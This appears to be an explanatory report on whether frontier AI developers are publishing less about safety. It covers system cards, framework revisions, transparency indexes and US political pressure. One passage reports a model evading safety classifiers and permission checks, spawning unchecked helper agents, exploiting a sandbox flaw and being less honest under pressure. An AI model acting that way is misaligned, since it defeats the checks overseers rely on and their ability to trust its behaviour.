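# What happens to external oversight when AI developers go quiet about safety work

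## What AI developers report about safety, and what going quiet means

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test those models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and publish some of the results. Much of this disclosure is voluntary, though California and the European Union now require some of it. External oversight is scrutiny of a developer by anyone it does not control, including regulators, courts, evaluators, researchers, journalists, investors and customers. This oversight depends heavily on what developers publish, because outsiders rarely see the tests themselves.

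A developer goes quiet when it publishes less about its safety work than it did before. The work itself may have grown, shrunk or stopped, and the developer may be telling a regulator what it no longer tells the public.

### The documents

The best-known document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Many people call it a "model card". Strictly, that older term covers only the model, not the product around it, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the two terms overlap in practice.

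Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. Both are the same model, but Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards in fields such as biology. The card covers catastrophic risk, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's own welfare, and general capabilities.

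The biology chapter shows the level of detail. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model passes the lower one if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as past the lower threshold and judges, with some uncertainty, that it falls short of the higher. Part of the evidence comes from specialists who worked through attack scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Readers who distrust Anthropic's verdict can at least see that the experts disagreed.

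Much of the card is unflattering. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with those checks switched off. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, so few outsiders could have noticed if it had left out the worst results.

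OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out two days later, is similarly mixed. OpenAI describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, but with reasoning that is harder to monitor. OpenAI has also revised the card since publication. It keeps a dated change log at the top, and within three weeks had corrected a set of misconfigured health scores.

Unlike a system card, which describes one model at one moment, a safety framework is a standing policy. Developers give these frameworks names like Responsible Scaling Policy or Preparedness Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes them as documents in which a developer defines which capabilities count as dangerous, commits to testing for them, and specifies what follows if a model has them. Twelve developers published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling,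 Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most developers attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions such as pausing development. Some frameworks therefore gave outsiders little to hold a developer to from the start.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which are newer and cover all of its models at once, explaining how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together. It issued the first under version 3 of its framework in February 2026. The August edition ran to 186 pages and disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was impressed by how much alarming material Anthropic had voluntarily revealed, on the presumption that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of any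 such report rely on the same presumption.

Incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) collects cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate how much speed, scale and depth AI added to each. Finally, developers publish safety research, which includes papers on how to train, test and monitor models, sometimes with code. This is probably the easiest kind of reporting to stop without anyone noticing, because nobody knows which papers to expect, whereas people ask for the system card when a model comes out without one.

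A developer can go quiet about safety while still publishing the same documents. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models anyone can download and run. Of these, 498 had a model card, but only 376 had safety-specific fields. The safety sections often gave only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, not based on any test.

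### Who reads them

Regulators and auditors read a developer's safety framework to learn what the developer has promised. Stelling and colleagues list other users of framework assessments: investors estimating their exposure to AI risk, companies that build on a model and may inherit its liabilities, and civil society groups deciding where to campaign. Rival developers also read the frameworks, and once one developer has committed to a measure, the others find it harder to argue that the measure is impractical. Rivals use each other's results too. Anthropic took most of the competitor figures in its September card from the competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards.

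Outside evaluators read developers' safety reports most closely. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, used an unredacted copy to review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, March 2026). In May, METR published a second review, of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text in ways the review anticipated (METR, May 2026). When a developer publishes its argument, reviewers can correct it and the public can check whether the developer made the corrections.

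Investors' advisers are quicker but less thorough. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, published one day after the model came out, the market analyst Patience (2026) reported the decline in monitorability alongside the model's benchmark wins. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, the successor to Fable 5.1, refers customers to a newer system card for safety results.

Journalists and bloggers look for anything odd in what developers publish. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, in which it disclosed that it had made the model less effective on requests to help build frontier language models. A day later, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Willison (2026) passed on Jonathon Ready's complaint that users would be unable to tell when this happened. By June 11, the change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)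 for Fable 5 contained an entry on the safeguard, and in the revised description the model falls back to one of Anthropic's Opus models instead. Critics could hardly have objected to the hidden restriction if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

### Four situations that look alike

Meta released no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, and Google released the Gemini 2.5 model card so late that British lawmakers took the matter up. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) cites both as examples in its account of falling transparency scores. Both examples are about publishing, and the missing report alone doesn't show how much testing Meta did. At least four different situations would have looked the same to an outsider.

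A developer that stops publicising its safety work may still be doing it. The developer may fear lawsuits or political attack, or may not want to spare the staff to write the work up.

The developer may also have cut the work, which is not always a bad sign. Anthropic said in its September card that it intends to drop a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade screening, because it doubts that the scores are a good guide to what would work in a laboratory. OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) because recent models had come close to the maximum score. Because both companies gave reasons, readers of their next cards will know why those results are missing. Without the reasons, a smaller budget would have been just as plausible an explanation.

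A third possibility is that the developer never did the work. Anthropic says it may skip expensive studies, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, for models that do not push the frontier. Most omissions come with no such notice. Stanford HAI found that xAI and Midjourney shared no information about the risks of their models or the steps they take to reduce them. The two companies may have done careful work without publishing it, or they may have done none.

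The fourth is confidential reporting, in which the developer gives the information to a regulator, auditor or industry body without publishing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines the models that developers use in-house for their own research, the source of much of the sensitive information. It recommends giving summaries to the public and details to trusted outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI have already given British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safety classifiers. The testers found ways around the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. This is real scrutiny, but the public sees little of it, and everyone else has to trust the recipient to read the information and act on it.

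A developer can be in several of these situations at once. For example, its biosecurity tests might go to a government institute while its work on political bias has lapsed.

Security complicates all four. Some details would help a reader build a weapon or defeat a safeguard, and a responsible developer withholds them regardless of its usual disclosure habits. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this the transparency-security trade-off. It also applies to information about which models have safeguards. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) points out that listing child-safety safeguards in model cards lets well-meaning users identify protected models, but also lets offenders identify unprotected ones.

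Security is also a convenient excuse for withholding text, so it matters whether anyone independent has seen what was removed. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed every redacted passage to METR and to an internal review team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) found them justified on balance. For the August 2026 report, Anthropic had one of its own Claude models review its assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review criticized Anthropic for redacting an entire incident, one of the most informative about alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticism fair. A good reason to withhold an incident's details doesn't necessarily justify withholding the whole incident.

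### Greenhushing and safetywashing

Research on environmental reporting has a word for the first of the four situations. Greenhushing means deliberately telling the public less about environmental work than a company actually does. Font, Elgammal and Lamond (2016), in *Greenhushing*, treat it as the converse of greenwashing, in which a company advertises environmental virtues it does not have. They sort firms by how well they perform and how much they say about it:

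| | Poor environmental performance | Good environmental performance |
|---|---|---|
| **Says a lot** | Greenwashing | Vocal green |
| **Says little** | Silent brown | Greenhushing (silent green) |

Safetywashing, the AI counterpart of the top-left cell, means presenting work as making AI safer when it does little or nothing for safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the term to benchmarks and asked whether the tests that developers cite as evidence of safety progress measure safety at all. Safetywashing is the reverse of greenhushing, in which a company does more than it says. A developer can do both, promoting a flattering result in one area while keeping quiet about solid work in another.

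The firms in the bottom row are the hardest for an outsider to tell apart, because silent brown and silent green firms publish the same amount. Calling a silence greenhushing assumes that good work lies behind it. Environmental researchers can sometimes test that assumption by measuring. A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, but there is no agreed way to show that an AI company is doing safety wrong. The comment was about exposing false claims, but it applies equally to crediting hidden work.

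The Conversation's *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins* (2025) argues that greenhushing could do as much damage as greenwashing, because the wider discussion of sustainability weakens when companies play down what they do.

### What to ask about a silence

When a developer goes quiet about its safety work, it can harm accountability, peer learning and outside verification. Outsiders may no longer be able to compare what the developer promised with what it did. Other developers and researchers can't learn from methods and mistakes that the developer no longer describes. Independent parties may also lack enough material to test its claims.

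These losses do not always occur together. A confidential report may keep a regulator well informed but give rival laboratories nothing to learn from.

The order in which a reader takes the questions matters. The first is whether the developer has actually gone quiet, since a card that seems to be missing may only be late, or may have moved into a document with another name. The second is why, and the explanation could be a lawsuit, a change of government, a security concern or a departed team. The same gap means different things under different explanations, so a reader can safely infer what has happened to the safety work only after looking for the explanation. The next question is what has been lost and to whom, which depends on who used the missing information. The last is what other checks exist, such as an evaluator with access inside the company, or tests that outsiders can run on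 the released model.

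## How to establish that a developer is saying less

An outsider needs a record of what a developer used to say to show that it is now saying less. The documents are public, but developers replace files, change formats and release one model under several names. Most published scorecards also rate companies at only one point in time. Outsiders can most easily check whether the expected document came out, and how long after the model.

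### Missing and late system cards

The best-known cases from 2025 and 2026 are these:

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Early 2025 | System card weeks after launch |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | Model card on April 16, revised on April 28 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None at launch and none planned |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by July 17 |
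| xAI Grok 4.5 | 2026 | Press reported no card, but xAI hosts one |
| xAI Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | Press reported no card, but xAI hosts one |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | System card on September 3; a watchdog says promised risk assessments are missing |

Google told reporters on April 2, 2025 that a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still published nothing a week later, and noted that the model card for Deep Research was also late. TIME reported that Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out 22 days after the model and had eight pages, with only a brief section on safety tests. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager".

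The length of a delay depends on which release it is counted from. The 22 days run from the release of an "Experimental" version. Google published the model card on the same day as a "Preview" version, so the card was on time if counted from the Preview. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, says in its timeline *Open Letter Background Information* that the two versions were essentially the same model. The earlier date is the better one for external oversight, because people could use the model and run into its faults from then on.

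What the developer had promised also matters. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that sixty British lawmakers had signed PauseAI's letter accusing Google of breaking its safety commitments. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments. Its commitment to report publicly on its models set no deadline, and PauseAI claims only that the delay in reporting violated the commitment's "spirit".

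Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists June 27, 2025 beside Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that is the date Google last updated the card. Anyone measuring how late the card was first published needs an archived copy or a news report from the time.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining to reporters that it "is not a frontier model", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI also said the model beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. If a developer decides which of its models need a card, it can publish fewer cards while still publishing every card it says is needed, so an outsider has to decide in advance which releases to count.

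xAI's record is harder to read. When it released Grok 4, it said it had tested the model internally but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). By the following April it was publishing more. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests for malicious use and loss of control, and for dangerous capabilities in weapons, hacking and manipulation. Then the trade outlet Forkast reported that xAI had released Grok 4.5 without a model card, and in Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* it described Grok 4.6 as the second release in a row to lack one. Yet xAI hosts a model card for Grok 4.5 and another for Grok 4.6. It may have added them after Forkast looked, or Forkast may have missed them.

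The contents matter more than that discrepancy. xAI opens the Grok 4.20 card by saying that it assesses the model's "safety profile". In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI says the primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. The two cards would look the same on a checklist that only records whether a model card was published.

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows that a detailed card can leave out something the developer promised. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The group says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and did not do so for its Astra models. Checking this kind of claim requires comparing the card with the developer's own safety framework, which takes much longer than checking that a card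 exists.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to measure the content of what developers publish. Since 2023, a team led from Stanford has scored companies on 100 indicators, each covering whether a company discloses a particular piece of information about its flagship model or its practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

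The average fell mostly because the team scored a different set of companies. The 2025 edition added Alibaba (26 points), DeepSeek (32), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14), and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. For the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only 5 or 6 points, about a third of the headline drop. The remaining few points of the drop arose because the companies that left the index after 2024 had scored above average.

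Of the nine, IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, gained 31 and 16 points, while the other seven lost points.

The questions changed as well. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones. Some became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimized for late in training. A company that published exactly the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

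A company's score on the index could also fall because it stopped writing its own report. In 2024 all nine companies wrote their own, and they could earn points for information they first disclosed there. In 2025 Mistral and Anthropic didn't write reports, so the index team compiled theirs from public documents. Companies whose reports the team compiled scored about half as much on average as those that wrote their own. This may explain some of Mistral's 37-point fall, but some of the fall came from Mistral's switch from an open flagship model to a closed one.

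A developer can also say less by refusing to take part in a transparency assessment, and refusals don't depend on how the questions are worded. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies its team approached in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. The two groups were not identical, since the team approached 19 companies in 2024 and 23 in 2025. One company that declined said its staff were too busy.

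For a reader interested in safety, the larger difficulty is that the index covers so much else. It has 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy use. Only ten fall under the headings of risks and model mitigations, though a few others, such as those on incident reporting, also bear on safety. The total score can be a poor guide to those ten:

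| Company | Total, 2024 | Total, 2025 | Risk and mitigation indicators met in 2025 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 7 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 3 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 1 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 1 |

OpenAI lost 14 points overall and ended up below Google, but it met more than twice as many of the ten risk and mitigation indicators as Google did. OpenAI's total was low mostly because it was silent about data and computing. Meta scored badly both overall and on the risk and mitigation indicators. Because the team rewrote these indicators for 2025, the table can't show whether any company reported less about safety than in 2024.

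Wan and colleagues' best evidence of companies going quiet comes from a handful of direct comparisons between a company's old and new disclosures on the same topic. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2, such as help with crime and unqualified medical advice, but published no such list for Llama 4. OpenAI explained in the GPT-4 system card how it used reviewers and automated classifiers to catch people breaking its usage policies, and how it warned or banned them. Its card for o3, a later model, gives much less detail about enforcement. Neither comparison depends on the scoring rules or on which companies took part. Both come from an edition that assessed the flagship models of May 2025, so they don't show how the companies have behaved since.

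### Changes to safety frameworks

Safety frameworks need a different method, because developers usually keep the document and change the wording. Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks from the twelve developers that have them. Only seven developers had issued more than one labelled version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions, matching each commitment in the old text to its counterpart in the new one and noting additions.

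Zhu counts a change as material if it alters one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or trigger
- who has to act
- how binding the wording is, on a scale from "must" down to "may"
- what the developer will disclose
- the consequence of a result

Zhu then read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and asked what a person who read nothing else would learn. A change is announced if that person would know what changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the developer names the topic but leaves out the direction or substance, and silent if the developer doesn't mention it at all. The silent revision rate comes in two versions:

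strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

In Microsoft's February 2026 revision of its framework, for example, Zhu found 21 material changes. Microsoft announced 3 of them, partly announced 5 and did not announce 13. The strict rate counts the partly announced changes as unannounced, which gives (13 + 5) ÷ 21, or 0.86. The lenient rate counts only the 13 unannounced changes, which gives 13 ÷ 21, or 0.62. One of the partly announced changes reduced how often Microsoft promises to discuss improving the framework, from every six months to at least every twelve months. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which a reader could easily take to mean more frequent reviews.

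Eight of the twelve revisions, by six developers, came with some account of the changes. They contain 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. For about a third of the changes, then, the developer mentioned the topic but did not say what had changed.

The four remaining revisions are all xAI's and contain 88 material changes. xAI published no account of any of these revisions, so they have no silent revision rate, and the headline figure of 64% excludes the company that explained least. In the latest of the four, xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest on a particular test with a qualitative standard.

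Across all twelve revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers were also more often silent about weakening a commitment (70% of cases on the strict reading) than about strengthening one (52%). For example, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. In the next version, only an optional clause on outside evaluation remained, and OpenAI did not mention the difference in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

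On the lenient reading, however, the gap almost disappears, because 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Developers seem to have mentioned both about equally often but described the weakenings more vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write changelogs may just be more eager to describe what they have added.

These figures depend heavily on language models. A Claude model did the first round of coding and Claude models ran the reliability checks, so the coder was made by one of the companies under study. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other human coded any of the changes independently. When two further Claude models classified a sample as announced, partly announced or silent, their agreement with Zhu's final codes was 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.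 Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

The lenient rate is less reliable than the strict rate. It was 53% until Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and reclassified many silent changes as partly announced, which lowered it to 30%. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting by section of the document instead of by individual commitment lowers the strict rate to 49%. Nobody has applied the method to another industry's standards, so there is no way to tell whether 64% is unusually high.

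The silent revision rate measures how far readers can rely on a developer's summary of its own changes. When they can't rely on it, they have to compare the old and new texts themselves. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that the developer is publishing less. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, but its strict rate was still 67% because Meta failed to identify many of the additions too.

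To establish that a developer is saying less, outside readers need the old text, and developers sometimes replace it. Zhu found nine files that developers had swapped for altered ones under the same version label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as spelling corrections, but in one file Meta narrowed its framework's scope from models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones to models that exceed them. Two readers with copies of "version 1.1" could therefore disagree about which models it covered. Anthropic avoids much of this problem by publishing redlines (copies with every edit marked) for many of its revisions, but not for its largest, version 3.0.

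### Agents and company grades

Two other indexes are often cited in arguments about falling transparency, although neither was built to measure change. The AI Agent Index covers agents, products that use a model to carry out tasks such as browsing the web or writing software. Its researchers examined 30 agents, using public information up to the end of 2025. Only four had their own system card, 25 had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no published data from third-party testing, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Browser agents, which are among the most autonomous, lacked 64% of the safety information the researchers looked for, compared with 43% for chat agents.

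Those low levels of disclosure don't show a decline, because many of these companies may never have published more. The index is more useful for showing where to look for one. A developer can keep publishing thorough model cards while more and more of its customers use agents, whose tools and permissions create risks that tests of the model alone don't cover. Its documents would look as good as ever but cover less of what people use.

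The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

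The reviewers grade how safely they think a company behaves, so a lower grade could mean that the company said less or that it did less. They marked several companies down for weakening earlier promises to pause development at dangerous thresholds, and a company can do that publicly. Mistral objected that the method penalizes developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

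The institute's survey of the companies bears more directly on whether a developer is saying less. Five of the nine companies answered it, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. All three companies that received failing grades were among those four. The reviewers relied largely on public material, so they could find little to credit in a company that publishes little and ignores the survey, whatever it does internally. A failing grade is therefore weaker evidence about that company's safety work than it would be for a company that had answered in full.

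Participation in this survey has also risen. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies at first had little or no interest in taking part. Over roughly the same period, the number of companies that agreed to submit reports to the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell sharply. The two surveys go to different companies and contain different questions, so neither trend alone shows whether the industry is becoming more or less open.

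### Evidence that developers are saying more

Some developers publish more than they used to. Anthropic began publishing risk reports with a pilot in 2025, and xAI released a card for Grok 4.20 after its silence over Grok 4. The reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credit Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing "fuller frameworks", but complain that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

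Disclosure has also improved on at least one safety topic, protecting models from theft. An earlier study, which Wan and colleagues cite, covered 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had published nothing about how they were keeping that commitment. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, some for the first time because its researchers had asked.

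This is good evidence against a general retreat, and it suggests that the fall from 58 to 40 does not describe the whole industry. But much of it concerns the length or number of documents, and length is a poor measure of how much a developer reveals. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its framework ran to more than 14,000 words, by far the longest in Zhu's collection, and still left 58 of 86 material changes silent on the strict reading. Microsoft's account was under 300 words and did worse. Across the eight revisions, the length of the account was only weakly related to the silent revision rate. The number of separate changes a developer listed was more strongly related to it, although eight cases are too few to be sure of either relationship.

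A longer answer can be less precise. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported to the transparency index exactly how many chips of each type it had used to train its model. In 2025 it named more types of chip but gave only a rough total and an approximate split between two manufacturers.

Page counts can also suggest a cut in safety reporting that didn't happen. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 was about a third shorter than its June card for Fable 5, but Anthropic had published a risk report in August, and a minor update may simply have needed less explanation.

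A reader can check by doing for system cards what Zhu did for frameworks: take the last card for a comparable model, list its tests, and look for each one in the new card and the developer's other recent documents. Some tests will have moved to another document, and the developer will have retired others with an explanation. The reader can ask the developer about the rest. This takes hours per model, and nobody has yet published such a comparison across the major developers. Until someone does, the evidence for specific claims, such as that OpenAI said less about policy enforcement for o3 than for GPT-4, is much stronger than the evidence that AI developers as a group have gone quiet about safety.

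## How to tell political pressure from other reasons for saying less

A developer that has published less since January 2025 may be trying to avoid political trouble. In that period, US officials repealed an executive order on AI safety, renamed the federal safety institute and publicly attacked a leading developer. But the developer may also be protecting trade secrets, avoiding lawsuits or keeping dangerous details from attackers. It may be in a hurry, or it may have moved its reporting into documents that the law now requires. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and companies seldom explain why they didn't publish something.

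### Signals from Washington, January 2025 to February 2026

According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Revoking it ended this confidential reporting requirement but did not change what developers were free to publish.

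The next signals concerned the language of safety. At an international summit in Paris that February, Vice President Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety" (Kraus, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, 2025). A year later, White House official Michael Kratsios described the speech as an effort to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In April 2025, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of pushing "so-called 'safety' standards", which he linked to censorship over race and gender under Biden. Kraus traces such attacks to a suspicion among some Republicans that people who talk about AI safety are often really promoting left-wing social policy.

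On June 3, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the federal AI Safety Institute would drop "safety" from its name and become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". But its work on national security risks continued. According to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its task force for testing those risks had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

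In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Commerce Department's guidance on managing AI risks. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the plan in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* as applying mainly to the government and not to companies. The plan did not order developers to publish less, but they could see which subjects officials disliked.

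In October, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published a talk about AI risk, the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused the company of making "woke AI" and of trying to impose it through regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to a company's own advantage. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes the exchange. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He said he strongly agreed with recent comments by Vance, and listed "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" among the things Anthropic stands for. The episode is good evidence that publishing views about AI risk can hurt a company, but Sacks was objecting to a published opinion, not a system card.

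The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which escalated in February 2026, was about what a customer could do with a model, not what Anthropic could publish. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Other developers may have concluded that disagreeing with the government in public could harm their business, and that could make them more cautious about publishing too.

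### The change of direction in 2026

By May 2026 officials in Washington were paying more attention to safety. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* links the change to the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, and notes that American and Chinese leaders had just discussed AI safety in Beijing. On June 2, without a public ceremony, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before their release. PPC Land described the order as bringing policy back to where it had been 17 months earlier.

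In August the government discussed the new review framework with the major developers at the White House but did not publish it, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies wrote to Trump on September 9 asking for the text and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to new models.

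On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

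Political pressure therefore no longer works only against safety. A developer now has good political reasons to do safety work and show it to the government, but fewer to show it to everyone else, especially if the results are alarming and the president wants optimism. A developer that publishes less after August 2026 may be telling officials more than before, but outsiders will find that hard to check without the text of the review framework.

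### Anthropic's missing commitments

The clearest documented change of wording that fits the political explanation came in March 2025, when Anthropic removed several voluntary commitments from the web page where it tracked them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the removal. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta had agreed to the commitments in July 2023 at the Biden White House's proposal. They included security tests before release and work on watermarking AI-generated content. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) lists promises to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination among the missing items. Anthropic left its commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse images in place.

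Clark replied, "This isn't a change in substance." He said Anthropic was working on a fix and was still following the White House commitments.

The timing fits a political motive, since the removal came to light about six weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. The subject of bias and discrimination fits one too. The promise to share information about risks fits less well, because officials were not attacking that kind of cooperation. Clark's explanation is also plausible, since Anthropic had recently renamed the page and material often gets lost when a company reorganizes a website.

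The page now covers both subjects. In the July 23, 2026 version, Anthropic says it shares risk information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and researches discriminatory model outputs. It also offers archived copies of the page for each half-year since January 2025, so anyone can check for later deletions. If Anthropic removed the text to please the new administration, it didn't stay silent on those subjects for long. The removal is weak evidence that Anthropic had cut any safety work.

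### The other explanations

Each explanation predicts a somewhat different gap:

| Reason for saying less | What the developer is likely to leave out | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Political pressure | Subjects that officials attack, such as bias, and the word "safety" itself | Similar cuts before 2025, or in countries with different politics |
| Competition | Training methods, data and computing; results that make a rival look better | Silence about things rivals already know |
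| Fear of lawsuits | Sources of training data; evidence of harm to users | Frank reports of similar harms |
| Security | Details that would help an attacker | Silence about a whole subject |
| Haste | Documents that turn up late or are thin | A gap that lasts for many months |
| New legal duties | Voluntary text that a required document now covers | Information that appears in neither document |

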